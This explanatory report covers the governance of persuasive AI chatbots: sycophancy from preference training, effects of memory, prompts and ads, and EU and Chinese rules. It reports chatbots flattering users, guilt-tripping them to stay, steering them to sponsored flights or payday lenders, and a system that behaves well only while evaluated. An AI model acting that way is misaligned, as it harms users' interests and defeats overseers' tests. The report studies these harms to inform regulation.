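# Governing persuasive AI after release: monitoring, measuring effects on users, and re-approval

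## What persuasive AI is and why its influence changes after release

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence whose output changes what people believe or how they act. The main examples are chatbots built on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. A few of these chatbots are openly meant to persuade, such as those that sell insurance or coach people to exercise. Most have other purposes, but a general assistant that answers a question about mortgages, or a companion app that someone talks to in the evenings, still shifts opinions and decisions as a by-product of being useful or pleasant. After a chatbot's release, companies retrain it, rewrite its instructions, add features and offer it to new groups of people.

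### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Persuasion* is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, including honest argument. Suppose someone with a broken boiler asks a chatbot whether to take out a £2,000 loan. If the chatbot sets out the total repayment at two interest rates and recommends the cheaper lender, it is persuading them in an unobjectionable way.

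*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. Here the chatbot replies that a good parent wouldn't leave the children cold for another night. This reply works through guilt and need not contain anything false. *Deception* is manipulation that creates a false belief, for instance that the interest rate is fixed when it can rise. *Coercion* uses open threats, such as saying that the lender will tell the person's employer about their old debts unless they sign today.

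These distinctions follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which also acknowledges that honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, one reply can contain both a correct repayment table and the remark about the children.

If the guilt fails and the borrower closes the app, they have lost no money. On many philosophical accounts they have still been wronged, because the guilt was an attempt to bypass their judgement. This is *process harm*, the wrong done by a manipulative method in itself. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds, in this case a debt the borrower can't repay. Honest persuasion can also lead to outcome harm. The chatbot might use accurate figures to recommend the cheapest loan without knowing that the borrower is about to lose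 their job.

The two harms need different measurements. A reviewer can find a guilt trip in a transcript, but not the unpaid debt that shows up in a bank account months later. So researchers separate *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from *efficacy*, how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent link between the two in a study of 10,101 people.

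Two more terms describe influence that usually involves no sales pitch. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, the borrower writes "I can easily afford this, can't I?" and the chatbot agrees, although figures in the same message show otherwise. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, since the borrower may be right. *Emotional reliance* is attachment to an AI system at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. El-Sayed and colleagues list design features that foster emotional connection, including simulated empathy, claims to a relationship with the user and expressions of dependence on them. The resulting trust makes people more open to both good advice and manipulation.

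### How training on approval can reward flattery

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. First they train it to predict text, which gives it fluency and knowledge. Then they adjust it with human feedback. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to those choices, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other:

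P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is a reply's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Finally, the developer trains the chat model to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses that last step. In the idealised case, training multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the reply's score and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores.

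As an invented example, suppose a borrower wrongly believes that a very expensive loan is cheap, and the original model agrees in 30% of its replies. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. With β at 2, the share of agreeing replies rises to 49%. With β at 5, it rises to 76%, so a mild preference among raters has made agreement the model's usual answer. If the original model never agreed with the false belief, there would be no agreeing replies to multiply, and the share would stay at zero.

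Raters also judge a reply when they read it, so their comparisons don't capture the regret the borrower feels later, when the repayments start. Shapira and colleagues point to public accounts of models that got worse because training gave too much weight to such short-term signals. The best-known case is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

Raters' preference for agreeable replies is weaker than usually claimed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded replies in three large collections of human choices. The share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the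 correct answer.

When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable reply to such claims. So whether asking people what they like leads to flattery depends on whom the developer asks and about what.

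Developers can also have another AI model do the grading, but its written criteria can teach a model to flatter users even when nobody intended that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for pleasant-sounding values. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request had not mentioned agreement. Training a small model on 20 such values produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test replies, against 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. The difference was modest, but it kept growing as training went on. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement; randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

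### What changes after release

Testing a model alone can't measure how much a product influences people. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that evaluators must also study how people interact with a system and how it affects society, because whether a capability causes harm depends on context. The model and its context both keep changing after release, so the product's influence can change too.

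**Model weights.** The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they change with each new version of a model. Each time, the mechanism above can operate again, with new raters, new grading criteria or stronger optimization. A more capable model does not necessarily treat users better. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models recommend an expensive sponsored flight over a cheaper one. Larger models treated users much better in the Claude and Gemini families, slightly better in the GPT family, and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

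The **system prompt** is the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives with every conversation. A company can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt included instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it included only a hidden goal to argue for. Instructions meant to protect customers can also backfire. Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, and most moved in that direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini moved the other way, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A company using either model could add such an instruction and, without testing it, wrongly believe it had fixed the problem.

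**Memory.** Many chatbots now store facts about a user and insert them into later conversations. This is meant to be convenient, but the stored facts also give the model information about what the user would like to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people, then had several models give personal advice with and without that history. Adding a memory profile raised over-agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

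Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect seems to depend on the profile matching the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with memory systems than with models that reread the old chats, and much of it came from the step that extracts the facts to keep. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off reduced sycophancy in all five models compared, but a failure rate of roughly 30% remained.

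**Connected tools.** Search, shopping and payment tools bring in text that neither the chatbot's developer nor the company running it wrote. If the loan chatbot gets its offers from an outside comparison service, and that service starts putting lenders that pay it commission at the top of its list, the chatbot's advice may change even though its weights, prompt and memory have not. A chatbot that can submit the application also gives the borrower less time to reconsider. There is less evidence on tools than on prompts or memory. Researchers have begun to study tool servers that deliver advertising to AI agents (*Ads for Agents*, 2026), and Wu and colleagues leave open how tool use would affect their own results.

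**Advertising and sales goals.** Advertising has spread quickly to chatbots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform a little over eight months after its launch, and that ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI promises to label ads clearly and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers.

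Wu and colleagues tested a different, simpler design, in which the system prompt encourages the model to favour sponsors, so their results don't show that ChatGPT's advertisements bias its answers. Of 23 models, 18 recommended a sponsored flight in more than half of trials, even though it cost nearly twice as much as a non-sponsored one. The researchers also had models advise a customer in serious financial trouble, under a prompt that encouraged them to promote payday lenders only when "necessary for the user's benefit". Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time.

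Users can partly defend themselves against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models and found that a short counter-instruction from the user removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful, which is when a borrower most needs protection.

An AI product's influence can change when different people use it, even if the product stays the same. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject among the factors that make a person easier to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues' results in India mostly differed from those in Britain and the United States, so earlier test results may not apply when a product launches in a new country.

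A model's behavior also depends on who is using it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages whose writers seemed very open to it. If a service received only these two kinds of message, and the closed kind grew from a fifth of the traffic to half, inappropriate agreement would rise from about 18% to 24% with no change to the product. Apparent wealth also made a difference in Wu and colleagues' flight test, where models recommended the expensive option to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

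### Who acts, and in what order

Responsibility for these changes is split between the *provider* and the *deployer*. The provider develops the system, puts it on the market, and controls the weights and usually the memory feature. The deployer uses the system in its own service or work. In the loan example, the deployer could be a comparison website that writes its own system prompt and decides whom to sponsor. One company can be both provider and deployer. Wu and colleagues argue that websites should share responsibility for their chatbots with model providers, because most models will favour the user if prompted to. That seems right, though GPT-5.1's response to such a prompt suggests that a deployer needs the provider's help, or at least needs to run its own test.

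Regulators set and enforce the rules, and outside auditors check what a company says about itself. Users can complain, switch features off or ask for a plain comparison, but someone asking about a loan, for example, sees only one conversation and can't tell whether last week's update changed the advice.

Governing a persuasive system for as long as it is in use comes down to nine tasks:

1. Establish which manipulative practices the law bans, and what the bans miss.
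2. Find the legal duties that continue after release.
3. Set a baseline test, a fixed test of persuasion or manipulation to run before release and repeat on later versions.
4. Monitor live conversations for tactics and patterns that the test did not anticipate.
5. Measure what happens to users over time, where possible against a holdout group, meaning users whom the company picks at random not to receive a change.
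6. Collect and investigate incidents, and report the serious ones to the authorities.
7. Decide which updates need re-approval, a fresh assessment that the changed system must pass before release or to stay in use.
8. Have outsiders check the company's evidence.
9. Act on the results, by correcting the system, restricting it or taking it out of use.

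## What bans on manipulation cover and what they miss

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans two kinds of manipulative AI, and both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both are *ex ante* rules, meaning they set limits before a company releases anything.

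The Act leaves most of its key terms undefined. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) clarify many of them with definitions and examples, but give only the Commission's interpretation of the law. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means.

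### What each ban requires

A system breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone places it on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. That means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
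4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The bans also require a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

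For chatbots, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques matter more than subliminal ones, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The European Commission says that nobody has to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully", so the ban also covers a system that picked it up from its training data or because human feedback rewarded it.

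The ban doesn't cover a technique if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. It also doesn't usually cover hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up by accident, as long as the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health. It isn't obvious whether the ban covers sycophancy. A model can learn sycophancy from feedback, which suggests that the ban applies, but a provider could argue that it is incidental and cite efforts to train it away.

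The third condition can also be met without intent, because it covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants users to be healthy, but which pushes some of them into exercising without rest or water. If the provider took no suitable precautions and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban applies. The effect need not have happened yet. Following EU consumer law, an authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects. If the manipulation is too personalised for an average person to be a useful guide, as it might be with a chatbot that remembers its users, the authority may look at particular individuals instead.

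Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, context, scale, duration and reversibility, on how effects build up, and on how vulnerable the affected people are.

Article 5(1)(b) keeps the conditions about distortion and harm but requires the exploitation of a vulnerability instead of a manipulative technique. It also drops the requirement to show an impaired ability to make informed decisions, because the European Commission assumes that the protected groups already have less of that ability. Economic vulnerability can be temporary, and someone who is already over-indebted may qualify. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to people in severe financial difficulty in low-income postcodes. Targeting people by phone model or travel habits falls outside the ban, since those are only loose signs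 of wealth. Exploiting loneliness also falls outside it, on the grounds that anybody can be lonely, but can still breach Article 5(1)(a).

### Where lawful persuasion ends

Ordinary persuasion stays legal. The European Commission describes it as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's ability to weigh options and choose. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and exploits weaknesses. Consent can also make a technique legal, so a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and users freely agree. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, and obeying data protection and consumer law counts in a company's favour.

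The Commission writes that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This distinction is hard to apply because plenty of honest selling benefits mainly the seller, so who benefits is at most a clue to manipulation.

Even clear manipulation is legal under Article 5 if it is unlikely to do serious harm. The Commission's example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Accurate and open advice doesn't breach Article 5(1)(a) either, even if it ruins someone. The ban covers only cases that involve both process harm and outcome harm, so an authority needs evidence about both the model's tactics and their effects. Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between the two, so evidence of one can't substitute for evidence of the other.

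### A companion app that pleads

When a user of a hypothetical companion app types goodnight, the character replies that it hates being alone and begs for five more minutes. Users who get this reply stay longer.

The first condition is met, since the company has put the app on the market. The technique is probably manipulative as well, because the plea works through guilt, and a user who knows that the character is software may still find it hard to resist. The European Commission accepts that people can be aware of an influence and still unable to control it. If the company wrote the pleading into the system prompt, the case for applying the ban is strong. If the model learned to plead because users rated clingy characters highly, the ban can still apply, but the company can use the "incidental" argument.

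Distortion is harder to prove. A design document with a target for session length and a plan to reach it by making users feel guilty would be good evidence that distortion was the objective. Without such a document, the authority has to argue from effects, and longer sessions aren't enough because some people stay because they are enjoying themselves. The authority would want to know how long similar users stay when the character just says goodnight, and whether those who stayed had wanted to leave.

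The ban also depends on harm, which the guidelines illustrate with two similar companion apps. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour, and is an example of psychological harm. The second also uses human-like design and emotional technology to keep users engaged, but it is legal because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The invented app could turn out to be like either one, and it may be impossible to tell which on the day of release.

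The analysis would change if some users were under 18, whom the European Commission regards as children. The Commission recommends precaution where harm to children is uncertain, and warns about systems that simulate emotion in ways that foster unhealthy attachment in children. If the app pleads more with teenagers, or the company designed the pleading with them in mind, Article 5(1)(b) applies. If it pleads with everyone alike, Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence, and the authority considers the particular effects on teenagers under that ban.

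| Question about the app | What the company can know before release | What only use can show |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use a manipulative technique? | Whether the prompt or training encourages pleading, and how often it occurs in tests | Whether pleading increases after an update or over months of conversation |
| Is distortion the objective? | Design documents and targets for session length | Whether managers keep the feature after seeing what it does |
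| Is distortion the effect? | A rough indication from volunteers | How long users stay compared with those who get a plain goodnight |
| Is significant harm likely? | Known risks of similar products, and whether children can sign up | Lost sleep, neglected friends, dependence, and who suffers them |
| Is the pleading the cause? | Whether there is a plausible mechanism | Whether harm is more common among users who receive the pleas |

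The Act allows some research before release. According to the guidelines, developers may experiment in the laboratory with techniques that would be illegal in a consumer product. Testing in real-world conditions doesn't get the same exemption, though a special regime allows it with safeguards such as informed consent. A company can therefore learn a good deal about its model before release, but less about how it affects a lonely person who talks to it every evening for weeks.

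### What advance rules miss

Suppose the pleading makes a million people lose ten minutes of sleep a night. Together they lose about 167,000 hours a night, yet the ban may not apply. The European Commission lists the number of people affected among the factors that make harm significant, but also says that individual effects "should be always material and significant in each case". On that reading, a ten-minute loss does not become significant because many people suffer it. The ban might still apply because short-lived effects can become significant if they recur often, and these recur nightly.

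Some manipulation that falls below the threshold is still illegal under other laws. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, and the Digital Services Act prohibits manipulative interface design on online platforms. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that data protection law also restricts manipulation that relies on personal data, though it wants clearer guidance on how these rules fit together.

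The law allows for harms that develop slowly, but evidence of them is missing. The guidelines recognise that psychological harm may accumulate and stay hidden for a long time, and they set no deadline for it to appear. But a two-week trial before launch can't show how a year of nightly conversations affects someone's friendships.

Even after harm appears, its cause is hard to establish. People who are already isolated may spend the most time with a companion, so finding that heavy users are lonelier wouldn't show that the pleading made them lonely. The European Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company could neither foresee nor control, such as depression that began with events in the user's private life. It requires only a plausible link, which is easier to show than a proven one. Still, a company with good lawyers will be able to offer another explanation for almost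 any individual case. Comparison with a holdout group would help separate the explanations, but it can only be done once the product has users.

A company's own assessment also goes out of date when its product changes, but the bans still apply. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that "use" covers any moment in a system's life after release. An app that was legal in March can therefore become illegal through an update in June. An assessment can also mislead from the start. The guidelines' examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to recognise an evaluation, behaves well until it ends and then resumes its earlier behaviour. Such a system might pass any test before release.

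Vague boundaries make all of this worse. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the bans set a high threshold with some highly subjective elements. For its first annual review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission sorted 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It picked out around 30% for closer study, and about two thirds of those seemed relevant to Article 5. The Commission could not determine whether some of them fell under a ban. The immediate reason was that the database mostly held short summaries of media reports, but the bans also have conditions about impaired decisions and causal links that are hard to assess without the details such summaries leave out.

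A fixed list also misses harms its drafters did not foresee. The same review concluded that neither manipulation ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, because such systems don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. Only new legislation can add to Article 5. The EU passed such legislation in July 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* reports, adding two bans, one on non-consensual intimate material and one on child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. By then, at least eighteen months had passed since the incidents in the review, which is quick for a legislature but slow compared with how often chatbots change.

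### What bans do better than monitoring

Bans can deter companies even before regulators catch a violation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €700 million. For smaller businesses, the lower of the two ceilings applies (JURIST, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*, 2026). An AI companion start-up with €2 million in turnover would face at most €140,000. Such a company may have more to fear from an order to correct, withdraw or recall its product, which authorities can also issue, generally with a deadline of 15 working days.

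A ban can also protect a product's first users. Monitoring relies on data from people who have already used the product, some of whom will have been harmed by then. Article 5 forbids placing a manipulative system on the market if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission therefore expects chatbot providers to build in proportionate safeguards before release, including safe design, restrictions on use and controls for users.

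Supporters can add that a ban requires no measurement, which is nearly right. If the companion company's design document read "make them feel guilty for leaving", an authority would not need an experiment to establish the objective. It would still have to show that significant harm was likely, but known risks and common sense might be enough, especially with children.

The case for a ban is strongest against a product whose whole purpose is manipulation. The guidelines mention a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to commit fraud, and a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Requiring quarterly reports on the fraud chatbot's effects would make no sense, because its makers have no reason to report honestly and improving the product would increase the harm to others.

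### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a public enforcement case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series reported early in the year that no authority had announced action under any of the Article 5 bans. The series dated the power to enforce them to August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Four months without a public case since then is weak evidence that the bans don't work and no evidence that companies comply.

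The Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most others, so a companion start-up that rents its model from another company would normally answer to them. Member states had to name their authorities and contact points by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. Ireland's draft law splits the Article 5 bans among several existing regulators, including its central bank for financial services and its media regulator for online platforms. A complaint about a manipulative companion that also sells loans could therefore fall to more than one regulator.

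Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. This first enforcement test of the Act does not concern manipulation, on which the Commission is still gathering evidence. The Commission's May review put AI companions, mental-support chatbots and addictive design on a list for monitoring, on the view that the existing bans may already cover the most harmful cases.

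### Why each approach needs the other

Enforcing the bans in Article 5 requires facts that only continuing oversight can supply. To judge whether a system distorts behaviour, the European Commission tells authorities to consider, among other things, available information about its impact on people in real life. It also asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The companion company might truthfully say at launch that it foresaw nothing serious, but it could no longer say so after six months of messages from users who can't stop using the app.

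A ban can discourage a company from studying its users, because the findings may become evidence against it. The company may be tempted to look away, but ignorance is not a safe defence because the test is what it *could* have foreseen. Oversight without a ban has the opposite weakness, because a company might carefully measure the effect of pleading with users, find that it doubles revenue, and keep doing it.

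The ban on manipulation therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor for it. Article 72 of the Act requires post-market monitoring, but only for high-risk systems, and the European Commission concluded in its May review that most self-help chatbots outside medical-device law don't fit any of the listed high-risk uses.

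## Finding out which duties continue after release

The EU's AI Act doesn't require the provider of an ordinary companion app to monitor it after release. If the app is available in China, the provider has to file a safety assessment with the authorities there. From July 2027, the provider will also have to report to California each year how often the app referred users to crisis services. To find out which laws apply, a provider needs to know where its users live, what purpose it markets the product for, whether children can use it, who trained the underlying model and how many people have signed up.

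The laws also differ in what they require. A monitoring or reporting duty requires a company to collect evidence about a product in use. A design ban prohibits the product from doing certain things and leaves the company to determine whether it complies. Both apply for as long as the product is on the market, but a company can obey a design ban without keeping any record that a regulator could review.

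### Which systems Article 72 covers

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and, where relevant, study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

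A system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do, or because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The provider specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a coding assistant does not become high-risk just because someone confides in it every night.

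Annex III includes AI intended to influence how people vote, so a chatbot that a campaign builds to win over undecided voters is high-risk. A tool that only helps campaign staff plan leaflets isn't, because voters have no direct contact with its output. Most of the annex has little to do with persuasion.

Annex III also lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, so a loan chatbot is high-risk if it scores applicants, but not just for recommending lenders. Another entry covers AI that infers emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice. A companion chatbot that detects sadness in a user's voice could therefore fall under Article 72, but one that detects it in typed messages would not.

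An ordinary general assistant or text-based companion falls outside all of this, but that can change if someone else gives it a new purpose. Under Article 25, a campaign that turns a general assistant into a tool for winning votes becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the monitoring duty itself.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

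SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so its monitoring duty is not formally postponed. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with Chapter III, so a provider has little to check until those requirements apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave providers of Annex III systems only three months to use them before the requirements apply.

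Article 111 also generally exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. An election chatbot released in November 2027 could stay exempt for as long as its provider made no significant design changes.

Even for a high-risk system, Article 72 doesn't require a provider to measure persuasion. The requirements it refers to include risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The quality of the monitoring depends heavily on the earlier risk assessment. The provider of the election chatbot should monitor for covert pressure on voters if it has listed that as a risk, but if it has listed only factual errors, years of diligent checks could reveal nothing about how the chatbot persuades people.

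Providers of other chatbots must still make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the Omnibus did not defer this transparency duty. The duty continues after release, but a provider can fulfil it with a label, without monitoring.

### The Code of Practice for the most powerful models

The AI Act also regulates the models that chatbots run on. It places the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks whatever the chatbot is for. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

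The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with manipulation, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign still has the legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

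Every signatory to that chapter of the Code must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and *harmful manipulation*. The Code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Long conversations and influence that people can't detect are a particular concern.

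The Code draws a different boundary from Article 5, which can protect a single vulnerable person. The risks to assess under the Code clearly include a model that could help swing an election. They probably don't include an AI companion that makes one user feel guilty for logging off, though they might if the same behaviour affected 50 million users.

Signatories must monitor their models' capabilities, tendencies and effects after release. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must also give independent evaluators access to their models. If monitoring undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the signatory must update the report it filed with the AI Office. It must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every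 six months.

A signatory that runs its own chatbot on its own model must include that chatbot in its monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring of a GPT model, for example, should cover ChatGPT. A start-up that rents the same model for a companion app does not become a signatory by doing so, and it has no monitoring duty of its own under the Code. The model's provider may see the app's traffic but not its retention figures, complaints or experiments.

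Signatories also decide for themselves how much manipulation risk is acceptable. They have to define levels of risk that refer to capabilities and justify those levels to the AI Office. This approach suits questions such as whether a model could persuade voters on a large scale, but it is less suited to sycophancy, which is a propensity rather than a capability. The signatories' taskforce discussed manipulation in March 2026, but its discussions don't add duties to the Code.

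### China's rules for human-like services

China regulates companion services directly. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the law firm City-Yuwa, is a complete Japanese translation.

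The Measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. This includes care, companionship and emotional support through text, images, audio or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A homework tutor that becomes a teenager's confidant could therefore lose its exemption. The rules probably don't cover foreign companies serving China from abroad, because the text doesn't mention them, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

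#### Bans on dependence and manipulation

Article 8 bans excessive pandering that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their legitimate rights and interests. Like the EU's bans, both involve harm, but neither explicitly requires the harm to be significant. Someone who stops seeing friends because of a flattering AI companion therefore has a clearer claim to protection under Article 8 than under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

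Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction, even if nobody is harmed.

Article 19 requires providers of AI companions to offer an easy way to leave. Once a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and not prolong the conversation to keep them. The hypothetical app that asked users to stay five more minutes after they said goodnight could break this rule even if its users slept no less. The provider might argue that "goodnight" isn't a request to log out, but that would be harder to defend if its own logs recorded users closing the app straight afterwards.

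As well as protecting users, the Measures ban content that goes against "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for unapproved accounts of the Communist Party's past (Article 8). Another government could copy the rules on dependence without the political censorship.

#### Duties over the life of the service

Providers must set safety requirements for deployment, operation, upgrades and closure, and introduce each safety measure together with the feature it protects against. While the service runs, they must monitor safety, assess risks, correct systematic errors, handle incidents and keep logs.

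Some duties require providers to pay close attention to individual users. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must collect these contact details when users register. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.

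When a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user prominently that the content comes from an AI. It must also give users a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins describes the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users, but under the full text it applies to any user. A company that followed the law firm's description would send too few reminders.

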